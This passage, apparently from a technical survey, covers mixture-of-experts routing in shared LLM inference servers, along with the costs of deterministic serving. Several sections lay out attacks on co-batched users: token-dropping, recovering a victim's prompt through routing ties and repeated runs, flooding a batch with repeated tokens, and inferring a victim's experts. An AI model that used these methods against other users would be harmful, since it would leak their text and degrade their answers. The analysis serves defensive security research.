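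2. Keep R and replace the other requests with others of the same length whose tokens choose different experts. The batch has as many tokens as before, so L is unchanged.
3. At most L tokens now choose the expert, and all of them come from R. The expert has room for t and processes it.

R is the same in both batches, and so are its tokens' scores in the first MoE layer. But t gets the expert in only one of the batches, so the rule is not batch-independent. The argument does not depend on token order, so it also applies to order-invariant rules. It applies to rules that choose at random too, because t is certain to get a place in the second batch but has a probability below 1 of getting one in the first.

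A rule with a shared limit can be batch-independent only if an expert sometimes drops tokens while it still has room. Suppose such a rule treats every position in the batch alike and never gives an expert more than *L* tokens. If some request could place *a* tokens at an expert, a batch of *B* copies of that request would place *B·a* tokens there, so *a* can be at most *L/B*. The rule must therefore limit each request to a fixed share of the expert's places, which is a per-sequence limit.

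Giving each request an equal share of an expert's limit is impossible in decode, where each request has one token. If the limit L is smaller than the number of requests B, each share is less than one place, so no request could ever use the expert. An operator who wants batch-independent routing in decode must therefore let every expert accept a token from every request.

Ordinary traffic may rarely overflow a generous limit, but the proof requires only one batch in which the router picks the same expert for too many tokens, and an attacker can try to create one.

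### Ties

Expert choice also ranks tokens by score, but each expert ranks the whole pool instead of only the tokens that chose it. The order of the tokens in the pool affects which ones an expert selects only when tokens tie for the last of its L places. Even without ties, one user's token can take a place that another user's token would otherwise have had. According to Puigcerver and colleagues, dropping tokens in token choice wastes computation, whereas expert choice transfers it from an unlucky token to a lucky one.

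Yona and colleagues used ties to recover a victim's text, so a different tie-breaking rule seems an obvious repair. Suppose the attacker has arranged for one place to be left, and the victim's token and the attacker's guess have the same score:

| Rule for the tie | What the attacker sees | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier token wins | The result changes with the order | Allows the 2024 attack |
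| A random token wins | The result varies between runs | The variation reveals the tie |
| The expert keeps both | The expert always processes the guess | Load can exceed the limit |
| The expert drops both | The expert always skips the guess | A copy of a token can displace it |

Random tie-breaking barely slows the attacker, who can repeat each guess. A wrong guess gives the same result in every run, while a right one produces a tie, which it wins about half the time. The chance that ten runs all agree despite a tie is 1 in 512. Repetition also means the attacker no longer needs to control the order of the batch.

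If the expert keeps both tied tokens or drops both, their order has no effect, but the attacker can still compare scores. When the expert keeps ties, it processes every guess that scores at least as high as the victim's token. An attacker with a local copy of the model knows each candidate's score, so the victim's token is the lowest-scoring candidate that the expert still processes. If the expert drops ties, it is the highest-scoring candidate that the expert skips. In principle, a binary search would find one token among 32,000 in about 15 comparisons, provided that all the scores differ and no other token competes for the last place. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a real batch would fit these conditions much less neatly.

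Keeping every tied token also weakens the limit against the repeated-token prompts of Huang and colleagues. If rounding makes the scores of the repeated tokens equal, the expert has to process them all.

Much software does not specify a rule for breaking ties. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.topk*, which selects the highest values in a list, warns that the choice among tied elements may vary between calls. NVIDIA's *Top-K* documentation describes deterministic modes, but the only mode available so far may return any valid choice among tied elements.

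An unspecified rule can still be predictable. In the version of PyTorch that Yona and colleagues attacked, the GPU routine kept equal values in their original order whenever the list was long enough. Anyone can learn such details by running the same version.

The paper by He and colleagues contains two tie rules. Its equations keep every token whose score reaches the threshold, so token order doesn't affect the result even at ties, but the number of tokens kept can exceed the limit. Its published code calls PyTorch's selection routine and keeps exactly as many tokens as the limit allows, so the result at a tie depends on the library.

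### Shuffling the batch

Hayes and colleagues suggest that operators always randomise the order of the requests in a batch. This prevents an attacker from reliably getting ahead of the victim under first-come assignment, and it takes very little computation.

Shuffling works well against an attacker who only just fills an expert. In the experiment with 38 places per expert, the attacker's text initially sent 37 tokens to one expert and the victim's prompt sent one, so the search needed just one more. If 38 attacking tokens and one of the victim's compete in random order, the expert drops the victim's token in only 1 of 39 cases. But if all 84 of the attacker's tokens choose that expert, it drops the victim's token 55% of the time. (These figures assume that the software shuffles individual tokens. Shuffling whole requests gives somewhat different odds.)

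Kim and colleagues had already proposed shuffling individual tokens, in a method called Random Token Selection, to remove the bias towards the start of the batch during training. On a translation dataset covering ten languages besides English, the model learned faster with this method than with first-come assignment, either over the whole batch or within groups. They suspect that random drops also discourage the model from relying too much on particular tokens. However, these results concern training, and Kim and colleagues did not consider attackers.

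In inference tests on OLMoE at C = 1.5, random selection scored 4.0 points higher than arrival order and 4.0 points lower than ranking by score. An operator cannot combine the advantages of random selection and ranking by shuffling the tokens first and then ranking them by score, because the ranking undoes the shuffle except where scores tie.

Shuffling does not reliably stop the tie attack either. Over repeated runs, the guess sometimes comes before the victim's token and sometimes after it, so the result varies only if the guess is right. The attacker needs more runs but no longer has to choose the order. The victim's prompt normally goes through prefill only once, which prevents the attacker from repeating the test, but that protection comes from the service rather than the shuffle.

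### Running the batch twice

For especially sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch in two different orders and investigating if the victim's outputs differ significantly.

Comparing two shuffled runs doubles the computation, since the other requests have to be present both times, and it detects interference without preventing it. With 84 attacking tokens and two independent shuffles, the expert would drop the victim's token both times in 31% of cases, and the two outputs could then agree on the same wrong answer. The expert would drop the token in exactly one run in 49% of cases. Reversing the order for the second run would be better than shuffling again, because the expert would drop tokens in only 11% of positions both times.

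The check doesn't work when tokens are ranked by score, because a displaced token loses its place in every order. It can also raise false alarms, because ordinary requests overflow experts too. Even when an alarm is justified, the operator has two different answers and can't be sure that either is the one the user would have received if their request had been processed alone.

### Sampling experts and varying the limit

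The remaining suggestions make it harder for an attacker to predict which places to fill. Hayes and colleagues propose drawing each token's k experts at random, with probabilities given by the router's scores, instead of always taking the top k. The attacker then does not know which experts the victim's tokens will need.

The drawback is that tokens often go to less suitable experts. If four experts score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 1, sampling picks an expert other than the best one 60% of the time. Hayes and colleagues did not measure the effect on quality, but Riquelme and colleagues tested a more extreme change, replacing the routers of a trained image model with ones that chose experts uniformly at random. The model tolerated this in most single layers, but not in the last two MoE layers, and its accuracy fell quickly when they replaced the routers of several consecutive layers. They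 also found that adding a small amount of noise to routing during training improved performance, while changing about 15% of routing decisions in early layers and 2% to 3% in deeper ones.

Yona and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the capacity factor, the batch order, the input or the routing. A random capacity factor would disrupt their attack, which requires the attacker to leave exactly one place free. If the limit could take any of 20 values with equal probability, the attacker's arrangement would be right in one pass out of 20, so the attack would need at least 20 times as many passes. A random limit would not stop an attacker who wants to displace tokens rather than read them, because that attacker can prepare for the largest limit.

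Varying the limit also affects ordinary users. If C ranged from 1 to 2, OLMoE's average would range from 61.1 to 64.0 even with ranking by score. Hardware with fixed arrays would have to reserve places for the largest limit, C = 2, in every pass, while often dropping tokens as if C were 1.

Hayes and colleagues say that their mitigations short of removing the limit offer no guarantee, although their attack failed against each one. With the limit in place, other users' requests still affect when experts fill up. Their search was also poorly suited to random defences. They tested each change to the attack prompts with a single run, so when routing is random, the search may keep a useless change or discard a good one by chance. An attacker could average over several runs instead, but the published tests do not show how many would be enough.

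## Letting routing depend on the batch to gain speed

Several research teams have deliberately made routing depend on the batch to speed up decode. Decode time grows with the number of distinct experts the GPU has to fetch, so they argue that tokens should share experts the GPU is loading anyway.

The timings of Qwen3-30B by Oncescu and colleagues support this reasoning, as does a test by Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *ELDR*. They kept the batch at 64 tokens and found that one layer of the same model took 4.7 times as long when the number of experts in use rose from 16 to 128.

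The case also assumes that a token's lower-ranked experts matter less. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SERE* that a token's four highest-ranked experts had average weights of 0.415, 0.258, 0.182 and 0.142. If the lower-ranked experts contribute little, replacing them with experts already in use should do little harm.

### Opportunistic Expert Activation

Oncescu and colleagues published Opportunistic Expert Activation (OEA) in November 2025. It needs no retraining, and they use it only in decode. The version they recommend has one setting, k₀, which is smaller than the model's usual k:

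1. For each token, the software selects the k₀ experts with the highest router scores. These are the token's baseline.
2. It combines the baselines of all the tokens in the batch into a pool. The GPU loads only the experts in this pool.
3. It goes down the rest of each token's ranking and adds every expert that is in the pool, until the token has k experts or the ranking ends.
4. It rescales the scores of the token's final experts so that they sum to one, and uses them as weights.

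Suppose that k = 3 and k₀ = 1, and that three users' tokens rank six experts as follows:

| Token | Ranking | Usual experts | Experts under OEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| b | 4, 5, 2, 1, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| c | 2, 6, 4, 1, 3, 5 | 2, 6, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |

Usual routing loads all six experts. Under OEA the pool contains only the tokens' first choices, experts 1, 4 and 2, so the GPU loads half as many. Each token still gets three experts, although token a gets its fourth choice instead of its third.

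Oncescu and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions. Giving tokens more than the usual eight experts did not help, and giving them ten or eleven made predictions worse. Allowing extra experts only from a token's own top eight also made predictions worse, so on average adding even an expert far down the ranking was better than adding none.

They then served two Qwen3 models with at most 16 requests per batch:

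| Model | Setting | Experts loaded per layer | Time per MoE layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Usual routing | 48.8 | 175.7 µs | |
| Qwen3-30B | k₀ = 5 | 35.1 | 136.0 µs | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | k₀ = 3 | 25.1 | 106.8 µs | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | Usual routing | 54.0 | 119.4 µs | |
| Qwen3-235B | k₀ = 5 | 40.2 | 101.4 µs | 15% |

The larger model ran on eight GPUs, and OEA does not shorten the time they spend combining their results. These times cover only the MoE layers, so the whole model speeds up by less.

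On Qwen3-30B with k₀ = 3, accuracy stayed close to normal on all four tests. The largest drop was on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 60.2 to 58.6, within the variation between runs. On Qwen3-235B with k₀ = 5, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 68.5 to 66.1, more than the variation between runs. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no statistically significant loss for either model. A summary for the ICML 2026 conference, where Oncescu and colleagues presented the work, more accurately describes it as "largely preserving answer quality".

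### SERE, XShare and BASE

SERE, the method of Wu and colleagues, also starts by pooling each token's top S experts. When a token's lower-ranked expert is not in the pool, SERE replaces it with the most similar expert in the pool, using a similarity table calculated in advance from 400 short passages. If no expert in the pool is similar enough, the GPU loads the original. On Qwen3-30B with S = 2, the time per generated token fell from 44.4 to 32.8 milliseconds, and the average score over eight tests fell from 82.2 to 80.4. Giving each token only two experts was slightly faster but reduced the average to 14.3.

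*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) selects a shared set of experts for each batch. The set contains each token's top k₀ experts, plus the experts with the highest total router scores across the batch. Each token then uses the k experts in the set that score highest for it. On GPT-OSS-120B, with 16 requests per batch, k₀ = 1 and 24 additional experts, throughput rose by 7% to 13% and scores on three tests fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

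Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, set a fixed budget of M experts for the whole batch. They keep the experts whose removal would change the layer's output most. The score of expert i is

Dᵢ = Σ wₜᵢ²·êᵢ(xₜ)

where the sum covers the tokens t that the router sends to the expert, wₜᵢ is the expert's weight for the token, and êᵢ(xₜ) is a prediction of the squared length of its output vector. The software has to predict this length because computing it would require loading the expert. Each token then uses its highest-ranked experts among the M that remain.

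BASE guarantees no token any expert, not even its first choice. Abbasi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an expert that only one token needs may contribute little to the batch as a whole. They compared the methods on Qwen3-30B with 16 requests per batch:

| Method | Tokens per second | Average of eight tests | MBPP (short Python programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual routing | 845 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
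| OEA, k₀ = 2 | 1,191 | 70.2 | 28.6 |
| SERE, S = 2 | 1,224 | 70.2 | 29.8 |
| BASE, M = 16 | 1,350 | 82.5 | 77.0 |
| BASE, M = 10 | 1,464 | 76.4 | 59.8 |

With M = 16, BASE was 60% faster than usual routing with almost no loss in average accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two methods. Oncescu and colleagues did not test k₀ below 3 on these models' benchmarks, and Abbasi and colleagues turned off SERE's similarity threshold to match speeds.

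None of the four teams reports a live service that uses its method. They ran their experiments in vLLM or SGLang, and Wu and colleagues published GPU code that vLLM users can enable with one extra line. It is unclear whether either engine has adopted any of these methods as a built-in option. The teams include researchers from Together AI, Alibaba and Amazon Web Services, which serve models to customers, so these companies may be using the methods without reporting it.

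### Does quality stay the same?

Average scores can hide large losses on particular tasks, so some users of a server would be affected much more than others. With M = 10, BASE lost 6.1 points on average, but it lost 19 on MBPP, a test of Python programming, and almost nothing on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Some headline claims also combine the speed of one setting with the accuracy of another. Wu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.0 times for SERE with minimal loss of quality. They reached 2.0 on Qwen1.5-MoE with S = 1, but that setting lowered the model's average score from 48.5 to about 38 or 40, depending on the threshold. The speed-up also depends on traffic. For Qwen3-30B with S = 2, SERE cut the time per token by 26% at 16 requests per second but by only 4% at 32.

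XShare has a similar problem when combined with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Vankov and colleagues highlight a setting that raised throughput by 13% to 14%, and they describe its accuracy as competitive. But with that setting, the score on a test of reasoning over long documents fell from 48.9 to 43.3.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between teams. With S = 1 and no threshold, Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 55.3 across eight tests for SERE on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, slightly above the unmodified model. Abbasi and colleagues measured 26.3 on the same tests, and neither paper explains the difference.

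The two teams also disagree about whether one expert can replace another. Wu and colleagues found many pairs of similar experts, while Abbasi and colleagues found that experts chosen for the same token produce almost unrelated outputs, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04. The similarity measure Wu and colleagues use may explain part of the disagreement. It divides the difference between two experts by the largest difference between any pair in the layer, so one very unusual expert can make all the others look alike. In one layer of Qwen3-30B, nearly all pairs had a similarity above 0.9, while one expert scored below 0.1 with every other expert.

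The most important limitation of these tests is that the measured accuracy depends on which requests the benchmark placed together in a batch. Oncescu and colleagues note that their batches contained similar questions, which limits sharing because the tokens need the same experts, so they expect better quality in mixed traffic. Vankov and colleagues tested mixed batches, with one request from each of four benchmarks. In one setting without a guaranteed expert for each token, the score on AIME2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 24 points. In another setting without that guarantee, but with eight experts reserved for each request, the score fell by less than one point. Each user therefore seems to need some reserved experts, whether the software reserves them by token or by request.

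### The worst company a request can have

OEA guarantees each token its k₀ baseline experts. Oncescu and colleagues also tested the models with the baseline alone, which shows how much of the quality depends on other requests:

| Model | k₀ | Test | Baseline only | With sharing | Usual routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | AIME24 | 51.2 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | LiveCodeBench | 37.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
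| Qwen3-30B | 5 | AIME24 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | LiveCodeBench | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | AIME24 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | LiveCodeBench | 53.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 |

With k₀ = 3, Qwen3-30B scored 80.0 on the AIME24 math competition, but 28.8 of those points came from experts that other requests had loaded. A request that runs alone gets only baseline accuracy, because the pool contains no experts from other requests. If an operator left OEA on during a quiet period, the same question could get a noticeably worse answer than it would on a busy server.

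Abbasi and colleagues found that OEA and SERE get worse as batches shrink. With eight requests per batch and k₀ = 1, OEA's average over four tests on Qwen3-30B was 53 points below BASE's at nearly the same speed. Oncescu and colleagues suggest a larger k₀ for smaller batches, which would help when a server is quiet.

Raising k₀ based only on batch size would not help when the other requests in the batch load few new experts. Suppose an attacker fills fifteen of the sixteen places in a batch and makes all fifteen requests generate the same token repeatedly. These tokens have nearly identical vectors, so with k₀ = 3 they would add only about three experts to the pool. The victim's token would have its own three experts and perhaps three others that suit it poorly, compared with a pool of about 25 in the benchmark runs. The attacker would not need the victim's text or a copy of the model, but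 would have to occupy most of the batch. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

The "baseline only" scores may not be the lowest possible, because they measure the model without extra experts, and an attacker could try to add experts that mislead it. The rescaling in step 4 limits this harm, because an expert with a low router score still gets a low weight.

SERE also keeps each token's top S experts, but how it handles the token's other experts depends on the pool. When Wu and colleagues compared substitutes on Qwen1.5-MoE with S = 2, the average score was 47.2 with the most similar expert, 41.7 with a random one and 28.7 with the least similar one. Other users' requests determine which substitutes are available, so the similarity threshold matters for isolation as well as for average quality.

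BASE has no such minimum. Because it sums scores over the batch, fifteen tokens with the same top experts can easily outweigh one with different ones. With M = 10 and k = 8, two groups of repeated tokens could fill the budget. The victim's token would then go to experts far down its ranking. BASE does not rescale their low scores, so the layer would add very little to the token's vector, much as if every expert had dropped it.

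### Why a guaranteed baseline does not isolate users

Oncescu and colleagues write that OEA gives every token a baseline that does not depend on the batch. The number of experts in the baseline does not depend on the batch, and in the first MoE layer, neither does the choice of experts. But even in that layer, the batch can change the weights given to those experts.

In the earlier example, suppose that token a's scores for experts 1, 2 and 4 are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. With b and c in the batch, expert 1 has a weight of 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. If a token from another request replaces c and its first choice is expert 4, the pool shrinks to experts 1 and 4. Token a then gets only those two experts, and expert 1's weight rises to 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

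The layer's output for token a therefore changes. As with a dropped token, the change carries over into later layers, where it can alter the baseline itself. The guarantee sets a minimum number of experts for each token, but from the second MoE layer onwards it does not fix which experts those are.

Sharing could also reveal information about another user's text. Suppose a batch contains one token from an attacker and one from a victim, with k = 8 and k₀ = 3. The attacker's token has room for five experts beyond its own baseline, and the pool contains at most three, so the token uses every expert in the victim's baseline. An attacker with a copy of the model could try to infer these experts from the output. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed most of a text from complete lists of the experts that processed it. Here the attacker would learn only part of each list and would have to infer it from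 the final output, with many more possibilities in a larger batch. No attack of this kind appears to have been published.

None of the four teams considers users who write requests in order to influence or spy on other users. Vankov and colleagues come closest with their mixed batches, but those contain ordinary benchmark questions.

### The speed that independent routing gives up

An operator who keeps routing independent gives up these speed-ups. On Qwen3-30B with about 16 requests per batch, OEA would cut MoE-layer time by up to 39%, and BASE with M = 16 would increase the whole model's tokens per second by 60%. On GPT-OSS-120B, XShare would increase throughput by only 7% to 13%.

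It also depends on batch size. The figures below use the formula for distinct experts under uniform routing, with n = 128 and k = 8:

| Requests in the batch | Experts loaded, usual routing | Experts loaded, OEA with k₀ = 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 29 | 12 | 60% |
| 16 | 82 | 40 | 51% |
| 64 | 126 | 100 | 21% |
| 256 | 128 | 128 | Under 1% |

OEA saves the most in small batches, where each request also has the fewest extra experts to draw on. At 256 requests, the baselines alone need nearly every expert, so independent routing is almost as fast as OEA. BASE can still save time in large batches because its budget does not have to grow with the number of requests.

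Giving every token fewer experts gains some of the speed without any sharing, so routing stays independent of the batch. Using five instead of eight loads the same number of experts as OEA with k₀ = 5, so it should save about the same 23% of MoE-layer time on Qwen3-30B. Three of that model's four test scores held up, but GPQA fell from 60.2 to 56.2. Sharing therefore mainly recovers those four points for this model and makes the faster k₀ = 3 setting usable. Using five experts per token hurts Qwen3-235B more, lowering its LiveCodeBench score by 15 points.

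ELDR, by Choi and colleagues, is another way to save time without changing routing. In services that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, it records which experts a prompt uses during prefill and sends the request to decode GPUs whose other requests use similar experts. A request's expert use in prefill is a good guide to its expert use in decode. The correlation between the two averaged 0.69 across requests, compared with 0.18 for randomly mismatched pairs. Batches from a single field, such as law or medicine, needed 17% to 21% fewer experts than mixed batches of the same size.

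ELDR reduced the median time per generated token by 5.4% to 14.5% on average, depending on the model and the type of traffic, compared with sending requests to the GPUs in turn. Each token still gets the experts its router selects. But the content of a request influences which other requests it runs with, so an attacker who writes about the same subject as a victim is more likely to share the victim's batch. Sharing a batch does not affect routing when each token's experts are independent of the batch. If an operator combined ELDR with OEA, however, ELDR would tend to group requests whose baselines overlap, leaving fewer additional experts for them to share.

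## Whether independent routing makes outputs independent, and how to check

A batch-independent rule assigns a token to the same experts in every batch if the router gives the token the same scores. On real hardware, the scores can shift slightly with batch size, so a request's tokens may still go to different experts even though they don't compete with other users' tokens. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers every time, but it may be enough for an operator who only wants to prevent other users from reading or steering the answers.

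### How rounding changes a token's experts

A GPU multiplies matrices by dividing the result into tiles and giving each tile to one of its cores, which adds up all the products for that tile. A small batch may produce fewer tiles than the GPU has cores. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 result, which makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, while a data-centre GPU has more than 100 cores. In that case, the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial sums at the end, which is faster but changes the order of the additions.

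Suppose the hardware keeps three significant digits, and a token has one place left in its top k. Expert 3's score is the sum of eight products, of which the first is 1.00 and the other seven are 0.004 each. Expert 5's score is 1.01 no matter what order its products are added in.

| How the GPU adds | Expert 3 | Expert 5 | Expert that gets the last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core adds all eight products in turn | 1.00 | 1.01 | Expert 5 |
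| Two cores add four products each | 1.02 | 1.01 | Expert 3 |

On one core, each 0.004 is lost to rounding when it is added to 1.00. On two cores, the last four products add up to 0.016 before they are added to 1.00, and 1.016 rounds to 1.02. The exact sum is 1.028. Real hardware keeps more digits while it adds, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two experts are nearly tied at the cut-off.

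Near-ties may still be fairly common, because router scores decline gradually around the cut-off and each token is routed again in every MoE layer. Qwen3-30B has 48 MoE layers, so a 1,000-token answer involves 48,000 top-k selections. If one in 10,000 were close enough to flip, the answer would contain about five flips.

A flip also changes the layer's output by more than the rounding error that caused it. The two experts have almost the same weight, but Abbasi and colleagues found that experts chosen for the same token produce nearly unrelated outputs. If the two outputs are equally long and at right angles, swapping one for the other changes the layer's output by about 1.4 times the last expert's contribution. Wu and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.142 for a token's fourth expert, and at that weight the change is about a fifth of the length of an expert's output. By comparison,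 rounding a number to BF16, a common 16-bit format, changes it by at most 0.4%.

*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces such a chain in a running MoE model. Adding the outputs of a token's experts in a different order slightly changed the vectors, then the routing in later layers, and finally the state that the model carries to the next token. The experiment changed the order directly instead of varying the batch, so it does not measure how often batching has this effect.

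In a dropless MoE layer, the number of tokens at each expert depends on what other users wrote, whereas the size of each multiplication in a model without experts depends on the number of tokens in the batch, not their content. If the software chooses its order of additions based on each expert's load, other users' text can affect the rounding too. Software that uses the same order for every expert and every load avoids this.

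### Two explanations for GPT-4's varying answers

In 2023, users found that GPT-4 could answer the same prompt differently even with randomness turned off. In the blog post *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), Chann attributed this to competition between requests for expert capacity. This explanation assumed that GPT-4 was an MoE model with a capacity limit shared across requests, which OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report did not confirm.

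Thinking Machines proposed a more general cause in 2025. Server load varies, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of additions. The more common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last digit. The computation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control the batch.

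To test the explanation, Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, an MoE model, with random sampling turned off. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

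The fix did not change the routing rule, so capacity competition cannot explain the variation in that experiment, or why models without experts vary. But a server with a shared limit that some batches exceed will drop different tokens in different batches, even when its arithmetic is perfectly reproducible. Chann's hypothesis could therefore be right about GPT-4 in 2023, but varying answers alone are poor evidence for it, since rounding would produce them with or without a limit.

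### Do MoE models vary more?

If rounding can flip experts, the outputs of MoE models might vary more than those of other models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, with Qwen3-30B, which does. Each model answered one prompt in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of the prompt, and among 128 mixed prompts. Qwen3-8B gave two different answers, which first diverged at token 58. Qwen3-30B gave four, which first diverged at token 13.

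The size of that gap did not replicate. When Verma repeated the comparison five times, Qwen3-8B gave one answer and Qwen3-30B gave two. Qwen3-14B, which like Qwen3-8B has no experts, also gave two. Another MoE model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the most, with an average of 3.8.

These results are consistent with MoE models being more sensitive, but they do not establish it, because the models also differ in size and design and the original comparison used a single prompt. Verma did not record which experts the tokens used, so it is unknown whether any of the differences came from an expert flip. The effect also does not always increase with batch size. In the first comparison, Qwen3-8B's answer changed in the batch of 8 but not in the batches of 32 or 128.

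### Keeping the order of additions fixed

A kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) is batch-invariant if it adds the numbers for a given token in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one tile size for every batch and never split a sum. Thinking Machines found this about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, with a larger gap for very small batches.

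Attention is harder because a token being generated may have to attend to a very long text, which would keep one core busy for too long. The software therefore splits the work, normally into the number of parts that best fills the GPU. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of each part, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, however many other requests are running.

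An MoE layer also needs a fixed order for adding the outputs of a token's k experts. When several GPUs share a model, the order in which they combine their results matters too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a common method that passes partial sums around a ring of GPUs, the order of additions depends on a token's position in the batch.

The whole model slows down. On Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds for 1,000 short answers, which normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 44.6% to 55.1% on the same model with one of SGLang's attention options. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's throughput on Llama-3.1-8B fell by 24% to 36% when all the requests were available from the start.

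All three measurements come from models without experts, so they are only a rough guide to the slowdown in MoE models. The slowdown could be smaller in decode, where the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights and slower arithmetic may matter less. But each expert receives very few tokens in decode, and batch-invariant kernels lose the most speed on small multiplications.

Other methods may get the same result faster. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to fixed sizes so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

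### Support for MoE models in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang both offer an optional reproducible mode for MoE models. vLLM's July 2026 *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the mode as a beta and lists successful tests on DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and R1, several Qwen3 MoE models and both gpt-oss models. The mode needs a fairly recent Nvidia GPU. vLLM's documentation warns that it may reduce speed but gives no figure. The edition of *Batch Invariance* for Huawei's Ascend processors lists Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* guide uses Qwen3-30B as its MoE example.

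Turning the mode on does not guarantee identical numbers. *Vosti* (2026) tested both engines while varying batch size, prompt chunk size, prefix caching, and whether a token went through prefill or decode, and both modes still produced mismatched logits. An operator who needs exact reproducibility therefore has to test the combination of features the service uses. *Vosti* also notes that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for V4, so at least one major developer of MoE models considers them worth having.

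### Checking tokens after generating them

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, lets the model generate tokens with fast, ordinary kernels and corrects any differences afterwards:

1. The server generates a fixed number of tokens for a request in whatever batch is convenient, but does not yet send them to the user.
2. The model processes these tokens again in a separate pass that always has the same size, with padding if necessary. Most kernels use the same order of additions whenever the size is the same.
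3. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the server sends them. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass and continues from there.
4. The attention keys and values from the second pass replace the original ones, so that small differences don't build up.

The second pass handles many tokens in parallel, as prefill does, so it takes much less time per token than generation. Checking more tokens at once reduces the time per token further, but each mismatch then wastes more work. In one test, the server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

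LLM-42's main advantage is that it does extra work only for requests that need reproducible answers. With eleven requests running, one of which had to be reproducible, SGLang's own reproducible mode generated 415 tokens per second and LLM-42 generated 911. Without any reproducibility, throughput was 931 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be reproducible, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's mode in all but one of the offline tests, where it was 6% slower. However, the LLM-42 prototype cannot reuse cached prefixes across requests, and every request has to wait while it checks tokens.

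Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B, but they also checked that the method gives correct results on Qwen3-30B. For MoE models, the guarantee holds only if the order of additions at an expert does not depend on how many tokens the expert receives, a condition they do not discuss. The second pass has a fixed total size, but the number of tokens at each expert still depends on the other requests in that pass. The method also needs batch-independent routing, because under a shared limit the requests in the second pass would still compete for places.

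### Checking only the close calls

Batching would not have changed most of the tokens that LLM-42 checks. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed the next token in only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps where the answer had not already diverged. The changes usually occurred when the two most likely tokens had nearly equal logits. MarginGate therefore runs the second computation only when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. If the result differs, it replaces the token and its attention keys and values.

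Chu and colleagues chose, for each model, the smallest threshold that they tried at which every test answer matched the reference. With eight requests per batch, the extra time compared with ordinary generation was:

| Model | Steps checked by MarginGate | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
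| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate adds roughly half as much time as LLM-42 on the first two models, only slightly less on the third and more on the fourth. Its advantage also shrinks in larger batches. With 64 requests, MarginGate added 73.6% to Llama-3.1-8B's time and LLM-42 added 106.5%. MarginGate's thresholds come from tests, not a proof, so an unusual prompt could still produce a change that it misses.

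None of these models has experts, and MarginGate may suit MoE models less well. It skips a step on the assumption that if the token is safe, the stored keys and values are nearly right. Chu and colleagues confirmed this for their five models. In an MoE model, a near-tie in a router can change which expert is chosen even when the gap between the final logits is wide. The token would stay the same, but the stored values could change by much more than a rounding error and affect later tokens. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* suggests that this can happen, because it found that changes in routing made the stored state diverge. An MoE version might also need to check the gap at each router's cut-off.

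### Rounding as a security problem

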